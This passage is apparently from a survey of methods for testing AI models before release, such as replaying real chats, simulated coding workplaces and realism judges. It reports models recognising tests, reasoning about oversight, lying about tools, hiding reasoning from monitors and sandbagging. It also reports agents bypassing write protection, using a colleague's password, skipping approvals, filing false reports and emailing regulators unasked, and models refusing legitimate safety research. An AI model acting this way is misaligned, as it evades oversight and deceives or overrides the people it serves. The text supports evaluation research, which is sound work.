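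Hubinger and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because an unreliable method can still be very useful. In the earlier example of an agent that recognises all of its tests or none, 100 clean results left a 9.5% chance of misalignment, and more tests could not reduce it. If an internal search exposed half of all misaligned agents, including half of those that recognise tests, and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 5%. The weak point is the detection rate of one half, which is invented, like the other figures in the example. The company can use the 3/n rule to get an error bound from a clean run of realistic tests, but to get one from a clean internal search, it would need to know how often the search misses misaligned agents that nobody planted.

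## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer whose product is already in use has a large supply of realistic test cases that nobody had to write. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation. In the notation of the exact-copy argument, the history h comes from real use. The new model adds only one reply, so nobody has to imitate a user convincingly over a long exchange.

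### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers randomly sample user messages from the recent traffic of a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the prefix), and the candidate model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add what it finds, finalise the grading instructions for every item, and calculate how often each occurs, which gives them the forecast rates. If OpenAI releases the model, they apply the same grading instructions to its real conversations and compare the rates.

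Most safety tests don't allow that last comparison. Later use of a model can show that a forecast of 12 cases per 100,000 replies was wrong, but it can't disprove a score of 93% acceptable answers on a set of difficult prompts, because nobody can tell from that score how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, and conversations with attached files. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, through which other companies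 build on its models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about traffic like that of the company with the coding agent.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for these nine it could also read GPT-5.4's written reasoning.

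### What the researchers registered in advance

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts and planned tests in a public registry, along with three predictions:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses it in release decisions.
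- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher.

To compare two forecasts, they calculated how surprising the real outcome was under each. If a forecast gives a category the rate p, and the grader then finds K cases in N replies, the loss is

−(K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)) / N

On average, no forecast does better than the true rate. The researchers averaged the difference in loss between two methods over the categories. They then asked how often the average would favour the simulation this strongly if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

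After the release, the researchers made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. These were no longer pre-release forecasts, but by their account nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. After looking, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. Each correction made the simulation look worse.

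| Version of the forecasts | Better than assuming unchanged rates? | Better than Challenging Prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Comparison figures corrected, outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

So the forecasts OpenAI had before the release support neither claim of greater accuracy. The researchers also warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

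Challenging Prompts is a fairly weak baseline. The researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line through the results of only three earlier models in each category. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. OpenAI chose these prompts for their difficulty, and its system cards (the documents it publishes about each model's tests) caution that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

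The assumption that nothing will change is harder to beat, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The loss also gives common misbehaviour the most weight, and one common category, fabricated facts, largely decided the result. The forecast was 127.2 per 100,000, the real rate was 322.3, and GPT-5.2's rate had been 267.7. Without this category, the published figures favour the simulation overall. One of the two mistakes was also in this category, where the researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74. Because the result depends so much on one of 20 categories, it is weak evidence either way.

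As predicted, the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The threshold of 3 in 100,000 is based on the assumption that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour at least this common, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

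The audit may not catch everything that appears ten times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check on a related monitor, which rates the behaviour of coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers removed a category from the monitor's instructions, it still gave 95% of the level-3 cases a rating of at least 2. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4.

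GPT-5.1 provides better evidence because it introduced a new misbehaviour. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The researchers consider this limited evidence because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

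### How accurate the forecasts were

The main result is about predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common with a new model. Over three launches, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all categories, including dishonesty, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes that large.

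Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from three of the 13 cases, which concern extremism. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no direction, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Still, a test that no model fails cannot detect that extremist content has become several times more common, and the simulation got the direction right at all three launches.

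OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× for the forecast rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

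A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, so anyone could have done nearly as well by copying the old figures. Individual categories are more informative:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
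|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. No one could have predicted this increase from the old rates, and Challenging Prompts doesn't cover the category. Calculator hacking also became three times as common, but anyone who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected it to nearly disappear.

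The simulation had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the replay has some fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. These results favour the simulation, because a developer most needs to know about large changes. But the developer only learns which categories changed after release, so it can't tell beforehand which forecast changes are real and which were produced by the replay itself.

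### Where the largest errors came from

A replay can go wrong in two ways. Users may send the new model different messages than they sent the old one, so the old prefixes no longer represent the traffic (prefix shift). Or the replay may run the model differently from the live product, for example with different software or with tools that respond differently (poor environment fidelity).

Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves on prefixes from model Y, the forecast was r(5.4 → 5.2), and the total error is a product:

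real rate / forecast = [real rate / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

In the first bracket, the model and the users are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, only the prefixes differ.

For calculator hacking, the left-hand side is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. The researchers show r(5.4 → 5.4) for this category only as a bar in a chart, but they report that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The prefixes can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. When GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users in the replay, it used the browser as a calculator at most an eighth as often as it had in deployment.

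The exact-copy argument requires the model to run with the same settings in both places, and here it apparently did not. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. It makes sense that a behaviour involving a tool would be affected most, since whether a model misuses its browser could easily depend on how the software presents the browser to it.

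The environment was also the main source of the other large errors. This is good news for OpenAI, which can improve its own software but can't control what users will write. However, the two kinds of error can cancel. If the replay makes a behaviour half as common and the old prefixes make it twice as common, the forecast will be exactly right by luck, and fixing the software will make the forecast worse.

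Prefix shift was small in this study, perhaps because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products. Even so, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest differences were between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

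OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2×, and most errors were small enough to be chance. That figure covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the problem with calculator hacking is gone. OpenAI also replayed conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant change. The significance threshold was lenient enough that up to a tenth of the categories with no real change could pass it by chance.

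According to the same document, OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much since the previous release that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. Such checks after release make the method more trustworthy than an ordinary test, and OpenAI says it will prioritise them in future. Until then, the forecasts that have been scored against outcomes they could not have influenced are mainly those for GPT-5.4.

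### Whether the model notices the replay

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's prompted awareness on whole transcripts and its verbalised awareness of being tested for alignment. They also searched its written reasoning for what OpenAI calls metagaming, any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would like to see or whether the model would be caught.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
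|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Remarks on being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replayed conversations almost exactly match real ones on the first measure and are within a factor of 2.6 on the other two. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It recognised the actual tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write the answer to a file called solution.py.

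In 8 of the 15 tests of scheming, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested, but when asked, it classified almost all the transcripts from them as tests. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation.

The contrast between 5% and 100% applies to artificial tests. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional evaluations also use prompts from real traffic and don't have this problem. One of these, Challenging Prompts, is not in the comparison. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model reads earlier replies by a different model and might notice that it would not have written them. Most of these conversations are also harmless, so the averages would hardly change if a model were suspicious only in the rare ones where it had a chance to misbehave.

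Even so, a replay has an advantage over an invented scenario when testing a model that waits for proof of deployment before misbehaving, which is the kind of model that worries Kovařík. If the original user's messages contained details that nobody could plausibly have faked, the replay contains them too. A model that takes them as proof will misbehave in front of the graders. A model that knows developers replay real conversations can no longer treat such details as proof, unless it can check them against something live. For chat, replay is therefore an inexpensive answer to Kovařík's argument about cost. It helps much less with an agent that can investigate its environment.

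### A version for outsiders

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers tried the method on a public substitute. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. It holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of them.

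Predictions made with WildChat had an average error of 2.44× against real rates, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic. WildChat predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference could be due to chance.

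Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. On WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models that originally answered those prompts did not show it. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, including fabricated facts and lying about tools (by one measure, about 37 times as large as in the other categories). About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

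Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats may reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or clumsy refusals. The second explanation seems more likely, given how mundane the WildChat prompts are. They also concede that GPT-5.4 Thinking may have graded other OpenAI models leniently. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

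### What a replay leaves out

The new model writes only one reply, so the researchers never see how a user would respond to it. A model that flatters people a little more in each message might lead them, over weeks, into conversations that the old model's users never had. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. OpenAI still tests for such effects separately. For GPT-5.5, it ran long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, to find problems that might emerge only after many exchanges. GPT-5.4's real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast, which is consistent with a gradual effect, though the replay software may be the cause here too.

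Old conversations also can't contain requests that only make sense with a new ability. If OpenAI gives a model access to people's bank accounts, earlier conversations won't show what users will ask it to do with that access. Coding agents are also hard to replay, even without new abilities, because a single reply may involve hundreds of commands whose results the researchers have to reconstruct.

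OpenAI also doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in the importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tried on tiny models. This would require some idea of which conversations are risky.

The check after release can't reveal what the graders miss, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after. If a grader misses nine in ten cases of some kind of deception in both the replay and the real traffic, the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads its graders to wrongly report that a model fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than for another.

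To identify dishonesty, the graders rely on a model's written reasoning to show what it intended, but this reasoning may not remain informative. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that Astra can control what it writes there. OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch Astra secretly underperforming on purpose. Replaying real conversations would remove many of the cues that reveal a test, but if the reasoning is uninformative, the graders would still have to recognise deception from the reply alone.

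OpenAI developed this method, ran it on its own models, graded the results with its own model and published the evaluation. It reported failures as well as successes, and registering the forecasts limited how far the researchers could adjust them afterwards. No outside group appears to have replicated the work. Anyone can replay WildChat with a released model, but they would need the real rates to check the resulting forecasts, and only OpenAI can measure those.

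## Simulated workplaces for coding agents

A coding agent's session is harder to replay than a chat because the result of each command depends on what the agent did before. If the company's agent runs the test suite, sees a failure, edits a file and runs the suite again, the second result depends on the edit. A recording of an old session doesn't contain the results a new agent should get if it edits a different line or opens a different folder.

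Results can also depend on things outside the repository, such as a server that was down at the time or a package that someone has since updated. Rebuilding all of this exactly is rarely feasible. Letting the unreleased model work on live systems would avoid the need to rebuild them, but Williams and colleagues point out that this could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of sensitive information.

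### Inventing what a command returns

Their solution is a tool simulator, a second language model that writes what each command would have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, drawn at random from those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The simulator, which ran on GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- The original session. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt the result for a similar command. It can also reproduce faults, such as a service that briefly failed. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
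- The codebase as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had committed. The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy and return the true result, provided that they need no network or other outside state.
- A database of commands and results from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, which helps the simulator work out what a request would have returned.

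To measure the realism win rate, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the researchers tested separately helped, and combining them helped more.

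The researchers spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge, so the judge was not deliberately weak. But GPT-5.4 produced the real versions and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. The two models presumably work a little differently, and a perfect judge could have used those differences to tell the versions apart. The 49.5% therefore shows only that this judge could not find them.

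The first of these aids also becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's, which happens whenever the new agent misbehaves in a new way. If the new agent tries to merge its code without approval, and the old agent never did, the simulator has to guess whether the server would have allowed it. With read-only access it might look up the server's settings, but it cannot try the merge.

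### An imitation built from outside

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had no such store of internal sessions. They built their imitation of Claude Code on Petri, in which the auditor normally invents both the target's tools and their output. Without a fixed set of tools, the auditor tended to supply suspiciously convenient ones and return obviously fake results. The researchers gave it a fixed set and a detailed system prompt modelled on Claude Code's, but the auditor (Claude Sonnet 4.5) still made up the result of every command.

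They then checked whether the imitation itself revealed that a session was a test. They collected records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran the same tasks in the imitation. Because these tasks are as ordinary as the real ones, a model trying to tell the two kinds of session apart has to rely mainly on differences in the environment. In the sabotage scenarios, which run in the same imitation, it can also use anything suspicious about the task.

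On ordinary tasks, the three Claude models in the study (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5) performed close to chance at identifying which of two sessions was the test. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and the other two did slightly worse than chance. The researchers did not give this task to GPT-5, the fourth model. On sabotage scenarios, all three Claude models identified the test much more reliably, often because the situation was more sensitive and higher-stakes than ordinary coding work.

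Souly and colleagues call the first kind of recognition environment-driven and the second task-driven. Better simulation can reduce only environment-driven recognition, because rewriting a suspicious request until it looks harmless changes what the test measures.

If a task makes an agent suspect a test, that is harmless as long as the task would raise the same suspicion in real use. But an agent that finds a request odd also has a reason to look harder at its surroundings, and it might then notice flaws in the simulation that it would have ignored while fixing a bug. An agent that recognises the simulation at close to chance on ordinary tasks may therefore recognise it more often in the sabotage scenarios.

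### What the sabotage tests found

The researchers varied four features of each scenario: the purpose of the research (for example, making a model less likely to report its users to the authorities), the work involved, whether the research would change the target itself, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. An automated grader flagged a small share of the sessions as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the target had given a reasonable justification for a second-best choice.

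Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when it seems safe to do so, and that they covered few kinds of research and only one route to harm. They also could not read GPT-5's reasoning. Refusals limited the tests further, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. The auditor could rewind a session after a refusal and try another approach, but refusals remained common.

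The refusals also occurred in real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the researchers format text that described the test scenarios. It also refused to help with a project that edited transcripts to make models believe they were in deployment, until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused the second request even with the explanation. These are only two incidents, but they are a rare case of researchers seeing a model behave in its ordinary work as it had in the simulation.

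### Using the target to criticise its own test

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make simulated tests more realistic without anyone's private data. Their first method, critique refinement, puts each of the auditor's moves through several steps before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user's message or the output of a command.
2. A copy of the target reads the session so far and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
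3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

In the main experiments, the auditor wrote four drafts in parallel, revised each twice, and put the four winners through a knockout tournament. Most of the improvement came from revision. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among several unrevised drafts barely raised it. Each critique points out a particular flaw to fix, which a fresh draft may well repeat.

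The second method, DISH, runs the target inside the real harness, which is Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. Software intercepts the messages between the harness and the model. The target therefore receives the genuine system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. The auditor still plays the user and invents the results of commands.

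Ahlqvist and colleagues tried critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12. The judge in each case was a copy of the target.

| Realism win rate | Mixed scenarios, ordinary test | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary test | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
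| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

With so few coding scenarios, only the gains from DISH for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Using both methods together gave the highest win rate for every model, but for GPT-5.5 that was only 9%.

Even after the improvements, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pick out more than nine tests in ten. Less capable models do much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mistook the test for the real session in 66% of pairs before any improvements and in 83% after an earlier variant of critique refinement. The same variant raised Opus 4.7's rate from 3% to 11%. It also cut Opus 4.7's score for remarking on being tested from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. Anyone who relied on those remarks would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved, because the model could still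 identify 89% of the tests when asked.

Some of this recognition comes from the tasks. The real transcripts were 20 ordinary chats from WildChat and 20 coding sessions by research fellows, so a scenario in which an agent could copy itself out of its company stands out however well the auditor writes it. To remove this cue, the researchers took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original. Even with the best single method, win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, so the simulated environment itself also made the tests recognizable.

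In a similar check by Souly and colleagues, Opus 4.5 was 62% accurate, which is equivalent to a win rate of 38%. The newer models are probably better at spotting simulated environments. But the test in the later study was also harder for the simulation to pass, because the judges compared two versions of the same task and could look for small differences.

### Realism changes which misbehaviour appears

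More realistic tests do not always reveal more of the same misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that when tests became longer, more gradual and less blatant, an overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The models reacted differently even though the tests had changed in the same way for all of them.

In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was taking drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to do this when it found written evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stop, and could reach no one else. The realistic tests never combined these circumstances, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the company's own channels. GPT-5.5 also complied with blunt harmful requests more than the other models did in the ordinary tests, and the realistic tests contained fewer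 such requests.

Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite. It refused when the harm was stated openly in an ordinary test, but often went along when a plausible colleague buried the same harm in routine work, even if its own reasoning had already identified the problem. Opus 4.8 gave in more easily to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it. In these tests, it also skipped approvals and made false reports. The realistic system prompts added approval steps, and the ordinary tests were too short to give the model much chance to skip them.

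So an ordinary test could have warned the company with the coding agent about emails to regulators but missed the skipped approvals. But the result does not show that the models had been hiding their misbehaviour from testers. Critique refinement changes a scenario's events as well as its realism, and Sonnet 4.6 might comply with a quiet request more often than a blatant one even if it knew that both were tests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the realism while holding the temptation fixed, which is hard because a blatant temptation is itself unrealistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite similarly ambiguous work on Google's Gemini agents, in which sabotage fell almost to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic and also nudged the agents less.

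The computing used to make tests more realistic could also be used to run longer tests. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer tests with several attempts each, the worst attempt showed more misbehaviour than critique refinement had found, but it looked much less real. They recommend longer tests for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game their tests, and critique refinement if gaming is the main worry.

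The auditor also needs to keep each test focused on its specific purpose. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned that purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, and its tests drifted much further from their purpose. Most of the drift disappeared when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques for GPT-5.5's tests. Using the target as its own critic is also risky because a scheming model could give advice that makes its tests easier to recognise. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not study it.

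### Continuing real sessions

A tester can avoid inventing most of a workplace by starting from a real session. *LURE* (Igor Ivanov and David Africa, 2026) replays an agent's recorded work and adds one test request at the end. Connor Kissane and colleagues (2026) used an invented session but gave the auditor real system prompts and tool definitions. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding scenarios, DISH produced higher win rates than these prompts and tool definitions did.

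In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents. A language model chose a natural point to cut each session, and an auditor then imitated the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges with the agent being tested. Judges read the whole transcript but scored only what that agent did after the cut, so that the original agent's mistakes would not count against it.

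They wanted to measure overeagerness, which means going beyond what the user asked for while trying to help. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in three situations, which makes 900 audits:

- The user only asks questions about the code, and the agent may start changing files anyway. This happened in 6% to 31% of sessions, depending on the model, with Kimi K3 the most eager. The count includes edits to comments and documentation, which a human reviewer did not consider serious.
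- The agent's password fails while a colleague's working one lies in a nearby file. The agents used it in 1% to 6% of sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In some of the others, they never came across the file.
- The agent has to change a file that turns out to be write-protected. It removed or bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, with GPT-5.6 Terra at the top.

An agent might reasonably assume that a file's write protection is a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the third situation with a written project rule against editing such files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing the protection, but the judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule and then concluded that it needed to work around it. The result is consistent with an earlier report by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, that the model could be excessively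 proactive.

The realism figures come from 90 of the 900 audits, those that continue ten source sessions. The judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. The source sessions scored 43% against the same 30, so the continuations looked about as real as the sessions they came from. In another 90 audits, the auditor invented the entire scenario, and these scored 29%. Of the 900 continuations, 5 contained any hint that the target suspected a test, compared with 1 of the 100 real sessions.

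This 42% is not comparable with the 7% for Opus 4.8, because the judges were different. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target as the judge, while Lim and Neo used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that also served as their auditor. DeepSeek is probably worse at recognising simulations, given that even the fully invented scenarios scored 29%. It also judged the whole transcript, much of which was real. OpenAI's method was a more demanding test of the simulation, because both versions followed the same real beginning and the judge could concentrate on the part that might be fake.

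Starting a simulation from a real session can introduce a cue of its own. Claude models had written all the earlier turns in these sessions, but none of the three targets was a Claude model. A target might notice that it would not have written those turns, and the scan for suspicion of a test would not have detected this.

### The same task through a robot

Robots make it easier to see how much an agent's behaviour depends on the interface. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks with harmless instructions and a hidden danger. In one, the model was told to put away everything that needed to stay cold, but the fridge was for reagents and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. Each task came in six forms, from a chat question about what a robot should do to direct control of a simulated robot arm. The information that revealed the danger was available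 in all six.

The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models (two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) showed no measurable rise. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all models and settings, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. A company that tested one of the open-weight models by describing the workplace in a chat window would have badly underestimated the risk.

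Alt also had to deal with test awareness. In early versions the danger appeared immediately and the models often suspected a test, so he put one or two harmless tasks first. After that, visible reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. All three open-weight models were unsafe less often when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not.

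If suspicion caused the difference, simulations like this make the open models look safer than they would be in a real kitchen. But suspicion was also more common in the single-answer settings, where the models acted unsafely less often anyway. The comparison appears to pool all the settings, so the mix of settings could explain some or all of the gap. Suspicion also didn't reliably lead to caution. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the evaluation probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

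### Why a realistic transcript can still give the wrong answer

A realism win rate measures whether a judge can tell two transcripts apart, while the company wants to know whether its agent will behave the same way in both places. With a perfect judge, the two would be connected. Suppose that an agent skips the approval step in a share p of real sessions and a smaller share q of simulated ones. A judge that looks only for skipped approvals, and guesses when both transcripts or neither contain one, will correctly identify the real session with probability

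p(1 − q) + ½ · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

A perfect judge would do at least as well as this. If w is the simulation's win rate, the chance that the judge wrongly picks it, then p − q can be at most 1 − 2w. The same limit applies if the agent misbehaves more often in the simulation. With a perfect judge and a win rate of 49.5%, the rate of any behaviour could therefore differ by at most one percentage point. At 26%, the rates could differ by 48 points, which would make the limit almost useless.

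Even one percentage point is a lot for serious misbehaviour. An agent that skips approval in 1 real session out of 200, and never in the replica, could produce a win rate of 49.75% even with a perfect judge. Distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 160,000 comparisons. Real judges are far from perfect, so a high win rate does not guarantee anything about behaviour.

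A simulated result can be plausible and still be wrong. If the real server would have rejected the agent's merge, but the simulator reports that it went through, nothing in the transcript looks odd. Yet the agent never meets the obstacle that might have tempted it to misbehave. Such details can matter a lot. Lim and Neo found that one written rule in the project files reduced the bypass rate in two models from around nine in ten to zero. A replica without that rule would probably look just as real, but would lead to the opposite forecast.

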